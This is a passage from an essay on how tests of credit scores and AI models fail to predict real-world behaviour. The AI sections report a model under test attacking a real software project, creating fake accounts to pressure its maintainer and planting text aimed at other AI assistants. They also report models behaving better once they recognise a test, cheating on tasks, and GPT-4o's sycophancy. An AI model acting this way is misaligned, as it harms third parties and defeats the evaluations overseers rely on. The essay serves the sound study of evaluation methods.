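Even the best method prevented only about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, and most did little better than ignoring rejected applicants. This fits earlier research, in which Kozodoi and colleagues found little evidence that reject inference helps. In 2024 they estimated that better training could raise the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.1 percentage points, and that using the Bayesian method to choose an acceptance rate could raise it by up to 5.7. Several of the researchers had worked for Monedo, and they were testing their own methods on one lender's unusually risky loans, so a bank may not see gains of the same size.

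In the simulation, the Heckman model did very badly when a model made every decision, and it beat bias-aware self-learning only when staff overruled more than about a fifth of the decisions. A lender that doesn't know why some outcomes are missing could therefore make its model worse by choosing the wrong correction.

When people make the decisions, differences between them can provide some of the missing evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how bail researchers used differences in leniency between judges who receive cases more or less by chance. The same method could work for loan officers. Suppose a strict officer approves 50 of 100 applicants and 2 default, while a lenient one approves 70 of 100 similar applicants and 7 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 borrowers account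 for 5 defaults, a rate of 25 percent. The comparison gives no evidence about the 30 applicants neither officer would approve. An automated model with one cut-off doesn't provide this comparison, but a lender could learn something similar by moving the cut-off.

Lending to randomly chosen applicants requires the fewest assumptions and costs the most. Kozodoi and colleagues based their profit estimates on an average loan of $375 at 17.33 percent interest. If 66 percent of randomly chosen borrowers default and the lender recovers half of what they owe, it loses about $80 per loan, so a trial of 1,967 loans would cost about $158,000. A trial a tenth of that size would cost about $16,000 and still estimate the default rate to within about 7 percentage points. The lender's losses would be far larger for mortgages, and the borrowers who default would also suffer.

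### When the old score looks worse than it is

Testing a credit model only on accepted applicants makes the lender's future losses look too small, which makes the model in use look better than it is. But when the lender compares that model with a new one, the same data can bias the comparison against the old model.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. An old and a new score are equally good: each flags 60 percent of future defaulters and 10 percent of everyone else, and they make their mistakes independently. The lender rejects everyone the old score flags, which removes 120 future defaulters and 80 people who would have repaid. Of the 800 people it accepts, 80 default. The new score flags 48 of these 80, or 60 percent, and the old score flags none, because the lender rejected everyone it flagged. A test on the lender's borrowers therefore makes the new score look much better,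 although the two are equally good. Even a new score that flagged only 30 percent of future defaulters would look better than the old one in this test.

Statisticians call this range restriction, because the old score varies only within the range the lender accepted. Real scores have many values instead of two, so the old score can still rank the people above the cut-off, and the distortion is less extreme. The distortion works against new scores that resemble the old one, because a new score identical to the old one would also catch none of the 80. Exposure bias in recommenders has the opposite effect and favours candidates that resemble the incumbent.

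The American credit-scoring company FICO calls the effect truncation bias. *Truncation Bias in Score Validations* describes a card issuer that has required a FICO score of at least 680 and now wants to try a competitor's score. The arithmetic is sound, though FICO benefits if lenders distrust tests that its competitors win. The paper suggests lending to a small control group below the cut-off, or comparing two new scores that weren't used in the original decisions. Another option is to apply an equally strict cut-off to the new score before comparing. That treats the two scores alike, but it leaves a sample even less like the full range of applicants.

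### Classic FICO and the newer mortgage scores

This problem bears on a dispute over American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have relied on a score now known as Classic FICO since the late 1990s, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). In 2020 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), began to modernise the credit scores they use. It has since approved two alternatives, FICO's Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company owned by the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

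Anyone can compare the scores using the data that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish on the loans they bought. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* points out that both companies historically required a Classic FICO score of at least 620, so the data include almost nobody who scored lower. FICO estimates that this cutoff can reduce the measured performance of Classic FICO by as much as 15 percent in some cases.

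VantageScore's *Head-to-Head Comparison* (2025) used the Fannie Mae data and found that VantageScore 4.0 had predicted up to 49 percent more defaults than Classic FICO in the run-up to the pandemic. National Mortgage Professional's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up* reports that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objected that the sample contained only loans from 2019 with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. Classic FICO scores in the sample therefore ranged only from about 620 to 720, while VantageScores could cover more of their scale, which made it harder to tell borrowers apart using Classic FICO. AEI also objected that the two scores had been combined across credit bureaus in different ways. AEI calculated that the riskiest tenth of borrowers accounted for 32.9 percent of defaults when ranked by VantageScore and 32.0 percent when ranked by Classic FICO.

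*VantageScore 4.0's predictive power stands up to scrutiny*, a reply from VantageScore's side in National Mortgage News, defended the sample as a stress test of vulnerable borrowers and said VantageScore had also done better across ten years of data. It accepted that the data include only people who had passed Classic FICO screening, but argued that this helps only Classic FICO.

This argument has some merit, because the data also leave out Classic FICO's mistakes, the people it rejected who would have repaid. But the old score's mistakes were also missing in the example above, and it still looked worse. The missing loans would make Classic FICO look better than it is only if it ranked people near and below 620 poorly, which the data can't show. FICO is therefore more likely to be right about the direction of the bias. Its 15 percent figure is an upper estimate from an interested party, but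 VantageScore leads by only about 3 percent in AEI's result, so a much smaller bias could cancel that lead. The published loans don't settle whether VantageScore 4.0 predicts default better than Classic FICO.

FICO says that Score 10T could reduce delinquencies by up to 17 percent compared with Classic FICO. By FICO's own argument, that estimate is probably too high as well if it comes from loans that Classic FICO had screened.

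Comparing the two newer scores, Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0, is fairer because neither was used to decide who got the loans. On 1 July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released data that included Score 10T for the first time. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* reports that the actuarial firm Milliman found Score 10T did better than VantageScore 4.0 on all three measures in every year. On one of them, the K-S statistic, Score 10T did over 6 percent better. To calculate this statistic, one takes the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below each score, and finds the largest gap between the two shares. FICO paid for the study, but others can repeat it with the same data. Any remaining bias from the 620 floor probably works against Score 10T, because it has more in common with Classic FICO than VantageScore 4.0 does.

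A study by the research group Prosperity Now favoured VantageScore, according to Business Wire's *First-of-Its-Kind Independent Study*. The study came out in May 2026, before the Score 10T data, so it presumably compared VantageScore with Classic FICO and has the same weakness as the earlier comparisons.

Documents described in National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* show that FHFA overruled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had recommended only Score 10T. National Taxpayers Union's *Federal Watchdog Overrides Fannie and Freddie, Overruns Taxpayer Protections on Credit Scoring* reports that FHFA approved VantageScore 4.0 as well, after a review that included its own analysis.

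VantageScore 4.0 has since spread quickly. FHFA opened it to all lenders in September 2026 (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37 percent of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0 score (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). By late November it had over 20 percent of the mortgage securitisation market (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). Score 10T was still awaiting adoption at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in late September (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*). VantageScore 4.0 had weaker test results than Score 10T and leads the market largely because lenders could use it sooner, so its market share is no evidence that it predicts default better.

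FICO also warns about letting lenders choose a score for each loan. If a lender picks the higher score for each borrower, the choice will depend partly on luck, and the borrower will tend to be riskier than the chosen score suggests. This is the winner's curse again, applied to individual borrowers. The new rules may at least improve the data. If lenders now accept people who qualify under VantageScore but would have failed under Classic FICO, those borrowers' repayments will start to fill the gap below 620. The data will still leave out anyone both scores reject.

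### Equifax's fixed date

Even a well-tested score can go wrong in operation. On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. After the change, the server calculated some date-dependent inputs, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. It then applied scoring formulas, including FICO's, to the wrong inputs, and Equifax sold the results to lenders until 8 April.

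The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2025) reports that, by Equifax's own count, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 of them the error was 25 points or more. Thousands may have been offered worse credit terms as a result. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring system. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and paid a $15 million penalty that also covered its handling of consumers' disputes, according to CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*.

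The scoring formulas had not changed. A lender could have thoroughly validated a FICO score on its own applicants and still have received wrong scores for three weeks, because its tests covered the formula and not the server that supplied the inputs. The lender would have seen little sign of the error in its default rate. Some people with wrongly low scores would have been refused loans and left no repayment record. Others would have paid more interest than they should have and, if anything, repaid better than their scores predicted.

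## Language model products that passed their tests and failed in use

Companies that build products on language models can test more freely than lenders, because they can send a model any request before release and read the reply. But people ask a chatbot for almost anything, so companies have to guess which faults to look for. The software around the model can also fail, as it did at Equifax.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

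On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's review. It combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The combined model then went through four kinds of test:

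1. Offline evaluations scored its maths, coding, chat and personality on stored questions.
2. Experienced staff spent time talking to it. The company informally called these sessions "vibe checks", and they were meant to catch problems that the other tests might miss.
3. Safety evaluations checked mainly whether it would help malicious users, and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide. A bad result here could block the launch.
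4. A small number of users received it in an A/B test. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

The offline results for OpenAI's GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to check. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but no test in the release process measured it. The company had to choose between the good test results and a few testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

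The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The review could therefore hardly have blocked a release for sycophancy, because no test measured it and the only people who had noticed a problem had an advisory role. OpenAI had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The company promised to let such problems stop future releases, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give its testers' impressions more weight. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over deception in 2026 suggests that the first promise had some effect.

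### The same thumbs in training and testing

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly with reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

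Thumbs ratings were also one of the measures in the A/B test. OpenAI reports both uses without connecting them, but the overlap helps explain the good result. Suppose users who rate a reply give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of frank replies and 80 percent of flattering ones. A model that flatters in a tenth of its replies gets a thumbs-up 62 percent of the time. If training on these ratings raises the share of flattery to half, the figure rises to 70 percent. The A/B test then shows a gain of 8 points, and a bigger test would show the same gain more precisely. Retesting on fresh users, which removes the winner's curse, wouldn't help either, because they would like flattery just as much.

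The overlap was only partial, because thumbs ratings were one reward signal among several and the A/B test also covered preferences and usage. But those measures probably have much the same weakness, since they all record what people like at the time. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

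That should help catch flattery that users enjoy once but are tired of by the tenth reply. It would help less when someone quits a job on the model's encouragement and remains grateful for the support. To catch such cases, testers have to decide in advance what a good reply would be. For example, they could describe bad plans to the model and count how often it endorses them.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers

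A model can also get worse in use without being retrained. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, complained that its answers had deteriorated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the cause was three separate faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, which at first looked like normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

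One fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August, according to dates from Anthropic's status page that Willison (2025) collected. Anthropic had released the model in May, so no test before release could have found this fault.

Daily tests after release might have missed it too. Suppose a fault spoils 1 percent of replies, and the model normally answers 80 percent of a daily 1,000-question test correctly. The expected score falls to 79.2 percent, but chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the fault would be easy to mistake for noise. If the test ran on servers that worked properly, the score wouldn't fall at all. InfoQ notes that Anthropic ran Claude on three different hardware platforms, so a test on one is weak evidence about the other two.

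### Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

The most serious case of 2026 happened during a test. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

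In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted text meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

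An ordinary customer would have had a model with its safeguards on, so the incident doesn't show what Anthropic's products do in normal use. What the institute found when it investigated is still relevant to validation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task from just before the attack, this time with a second program simulating the internet's responses. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier steps, which is how models keep track of long tasks. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

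After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Of the other six models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where they called the attack harmful when asked.

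Most of these models would therefore have scored well for judgement on a test of direct questions. The researchers suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this because they lacked the necessary details of the training.

### Too few tests and the wrong prompts

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), give three reasons why tests before release predict behaviour in use poorly: the tests cover too little, their prompts are unlike ordinary ones, and models can recognise the tests.

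GPT-4o's sycophancy is a case of narrow coverage because there was no test for it, but an existing test can also be too narrow. OpenAI's standard safety evaluations include Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both produced no unsafe replies to the prompts about extremism. In real use, the rate of extremist replies rose about eighteenfold between those two versions, from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. Such replies were still rare, but the test results did not show the increase.

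Challenging prompts can show whether a model can be pushed into doing something terrible, but they are a poor guide to how often it misbehaves with ordinary users. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe replies to challenging prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7 percent to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. For violent crime, unsafe replies in the test rose slightly, from 2.1 to 2.9 percent, while the rate in real use fell by about a third.

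Tests of ability have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its staff's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when people graded the work by hand. So even a leaderboard free of selection could miss a large difference between two models at a particular job.

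### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common Mythos 5's behaviour was. Each challenge had a permitted target and gave the model opportunities to attack someone else. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, they read its written reasoning to see why.

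| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
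| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45 percent of the time, and the later models did so much more often. The researchers say they can't confidently credit better training for the improvement, which could come partly or entirely from better detection of tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

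Another reason to put little trust in GPT-5.5's perfect score is that the model held back mainly because the attack looked too difficult. It might do worse against an easier target, or if it were more capable.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated. A model that correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt may do things it wouldn't do to a real person. But during the July incident, Mythos 5 had also described the maintainer, a real person, as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

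The institute's comparison can't separate the effect of suspicion from other differences between the models. A small experiment comes closer to isolating that effect by testing each model under two conditions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line cut the share of runs with cheating from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, mostly on one artificial task, and calls it very tentative. Still, only the opening line differed between the two conditions, so the experiment is good evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change what it does.

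This could greatly distort the results of tests used to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a model cheats in 34 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and 7 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies nine tests in ten, it will cheat in about 10 percent of tests. A developer who expected the same rate in use would underestimate the cheating by a factor of more than three.

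### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to deal with all three problems by testing on what users had actually typed. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the incumbent model, and remove identifying details. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
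3. Run an automated search through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a set of graders, one for each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each kind occurs. The count is the forecast for real use.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about using a tool.

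The simulated conversations closely resembled real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from tests, it labeled 5.1 percent of the simulated ones and 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests. It gave that label to nearly all the conversations from traditional tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

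The forecasts had more mixed results. The table compares them with two alternatives, the Challenging Prompts and the assumption that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one. The first two rows cover three releases, and the last two cover only GPT-5.4.

| What the forecast had to get right | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rate would rise or fall, if it changed by at least half | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
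| Whether a rate would rise or fall, all cases | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Being closer to the actual rate, all kinds of misbehaviour | 11 of 20 | Previous model's rates: 9 of 20 |
| Being closer to the actual rate, if it changed by at least half | 8 of 11 | Previous model's rates: 3 of 11 |

OpenAI emphasises the first row, which slightly overstates the method's advantage. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the method is right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

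The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate highly with the actual rates. For the 27 pairs whose figures the paper lists in full, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.89 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.83 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

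Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, the researchers registered a prediction that their simulation would forecast its rates more accurately than simply reusing the previous model's rates. On the measure they had chosen, it didn't (p = 0.66). Many rates were similar for the two models, and for those the previous model's rates were hard to improve on. The simulation did better where rates had changed, but a developer can't know in advance which rates will change.

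The researchers disclosed that they had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before seeing its results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse. One raised GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000. Even before these corrections, the method hadn't clearly beaten the old rates.

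The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. As with Anthropic's servers, the software around the model mattered. The main cause of the error was probably that the simulation ran the model through different software from the real service, a problem OpenAI says it has since fixed. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

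Calculator hacking is also the best argument for the method. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the other methods could not have found it because there was no earlier rate to extrapolate from and nobody had written a test for it. The automated search did find it when the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, although this is a single, fairly common fault, found in hindsight.

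The conversations come from users of the old model, so that model influences the test, just as a deployed recommender influences the clicks it records. The researchers measured this effect by simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's users and again on conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. The difference was small compared with the errors that came from the software. It could be much larger for a model with new abilities, because people would use it for things they had never tried before.

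OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate could occur nearly 5,000 times daily. Developers therefore still need the hard, artificial tests for severe but unusual harms.

Models that act through tools are also difficult to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For a trial on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past responses. A model used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones picked the simulated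 one as real 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figure was 11.6 percent when the simulating model didn't have this extra material.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to notice a large problem.

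### Released models as graders

People can't read a million replies, so developers use models to grade them. In Williams and colleagues' study, the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier release in the same series as the models it graded. If developers choose a grader because it has been used as a product without complaints, they are trusting it to do a job it may never have been tested on.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true figure, so they will match and the forecast will look successful.

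Graders may also favour their own work. Hong reports that in Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce this self-preference and can increase it.

Self-preference matters most when a grader has to choose between two answers. Suppose a company's new model and a competitor's are equally good, but the grader, an earlier model from the same company, picks the new model's answer 60 percent of the time because it is more like its own. The new model will then appear to be better. If the company releases it and makes it the next grader, later models will gain by resembling it. Self-preference is probably less of a problem when the grader only has to classify a reply as hateful or not, as in much of the OpenAI study,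 though a grader could still fail to detect a fault that it shares with the model it is grading.

The usual safeguard is to have people label a sample of the same replies, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and compare. Williams and colleagues relied on graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports, and accept that these graders may be imperfect. The percentage of replies on which people and the grader agree is an almost useless measure when faults are rare. Suppose that 50 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, and that the grader catches 40 of them but also flags 80 honest replies. It agrees with careful human readers on 99.91 percent of replies, although two-thirds of the replies it flags are honest. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with them on 99.95 percent.

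It is more useful to measure the two kinds of error separately, after which the developer can correct the grader's count:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

In the example, the grader flags 0.12 percent of replies, has a false alarm rate of 0.08 percent and catches 80 percent of real cases. The formula gives 0.04 divided by 79.92, or 0.05 percent, which is the true rate. The result is sensitive to the false alarm rate, and if people had estimated that at 0.10 percent, the corrected rate would have been half as large. People can quickly read all 120 flagged replies and remove the false alarms. The 10 missed cases are much harder to find among nearly 100,000 unflagged replies, so testers have to give the grader known deceptive replies and count how many it catches.

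Human checks can go wrong as well. When peralice skimmed the runs in which a grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's explanations differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. People who check a grader need to see what the model did as well as how it explained itself.

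It also matters which people supply the labels. OpenAI has plenty of human labels in the form of users' thumbs ratings, but a grader that matched them closely would probably have given the April 2025 update a good score.

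## What a record of use without known failures can prove

OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it, but ordinary use revealed it within a few days. The best reason to trust a product that has run for years without trouble is that people have used it in ways no tester would have thought of, and often enough to expose rare faults. A fault that spoils one reply in 100,000 has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 questions, but it is almost certain to appear in a million uses.

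*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses a fault of this kind in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Only practiced operators could type that fast, so a test by newcomers would probably have missed it. The machine had been in use since 1982, but its operational record, meaning its known successes and failures in real use, looked clean until the first incident in June 1985.

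### From clean uses to a failure rate

Suppose that a product fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and that the uses are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

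*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After a million uses without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million. At that rate, a service with ten million uses a day could have 30 failures a day.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95 percent confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely a low rate was to begin with.

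The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice and report only a share *d* of them, a use produces a reported failure with probability *pd*, and the bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If people report one failure in a hundred, a million uses without a report rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 300 per million. At that rate there would have been about 300 failures. People would report three of them on average, but one time in 20 they would report none.

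The strength of the evidence therefore depends on *n* × *d*. If reviewers carefully checked 10,000 randomly chosen uses and found no failures, that would prove as much as a million uses with no known failures and 1 percent reporting. A record with a known failure can also be better evidence of a low failure rate than a record with none. With one known failure in a million uses and complete reporting, the upper bound is about 4.7 failures per million uses, compared with 300 per million when there are no known failures but only 1 percent are reported.

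The bound is also an average over all the uses in the record. If a chatbot has had a million conversations without a known failure and 1 percent were in Welsh, the bound for conversations in Welsh rests on only 10,000 uses and is 300 per million. Similarly, a million uses by 1,000 customers who each repeat one task 1,000 times may prove little more than 1,000 uses would.

### Failures that leave no record

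The share of failures that people report is seldom known, but there are estimates for road crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage go unreported to the police, according to Waymo, the robotaxi company. That makes *d* 0.68 for injury crashes and 0.4 for property-damage crashes, so a bound based on police records should be multiplied by about 1.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second.

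Crashes are hard to overlook, but other failures can be much less visible. In Michigan, reviewers eventually reversed about nine unappealed fraud findings for every appeal that had been filed, so appeals had exposed at most about one in ten of the wrong findings. A chatbot's user may never learn that an answer was wrong.

When makers withdraw a product that has failed, its failures can disappear from the record. Suppose that 1,000 products each fail 4 times in a million uses on average, and each gets a million uses. About 18 of them will have no failures, by luck. If the makers withdraw the other 982, every product left on the market has a perfect record. A buyer who applies the rule of three to any of the 18 will wrongly conclude that it fails at most 3 times in a million uses. This distortion, which comes from counting only the survivors, is called survivorship bias. The rule of three is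 safe for a product that the buyer picked before seeing its record, but not for one picked because its record was clean.

The people a product has harmed may also be missing from the record because they stopped using it. If a financial app gives bad advice to 100 of its 1,000 users, 80 of those 100 might leave. A later survey of the app's users would then find 20 harmed people among the remaining 920, or 2.2 percent, although the app harmed 10 percent of its original users.

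### What "proven in use" requires

Safety engineers have long accepted records of use as evidence, under strict conditions. They call a component with such a record "proven in use". The rules appear in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles. Schäbe and Braband, who worked for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland and for Siemens, derived the necessary conditions from the mathematics of rare failures:

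1. All the units in the record have to be similar. If somebody fixes a bug, the result usually counts as a different component.
2. The units have to work in similar, typical surroundings, with all the variation that is normal for that kind of use.
3. Every failure has to be observable, and somebody has to record it.
4. Somebody has to record how long each unit was in use, including any time out of service and the date it was retired.

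Schäbe and Braband point out that any good statistical sample must meet the same requirements. Records of time in use give *n*, and complete failure records bring *d* close to 1. If the component and its surroundings stay the same, the past failure rate is a fair guide to the future one.

The standards apply the first condition literally. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software file and the chip it runs on must be identical, and IEC 61508 requires a long history, for example a year or more. The paper describes this approach as the cheapest and easiest of the safety concepts it compares, with the drawback that developers can't improve a model quickly by retraining it. A company that updates its chatbot every month will never have a year's record for any one version.

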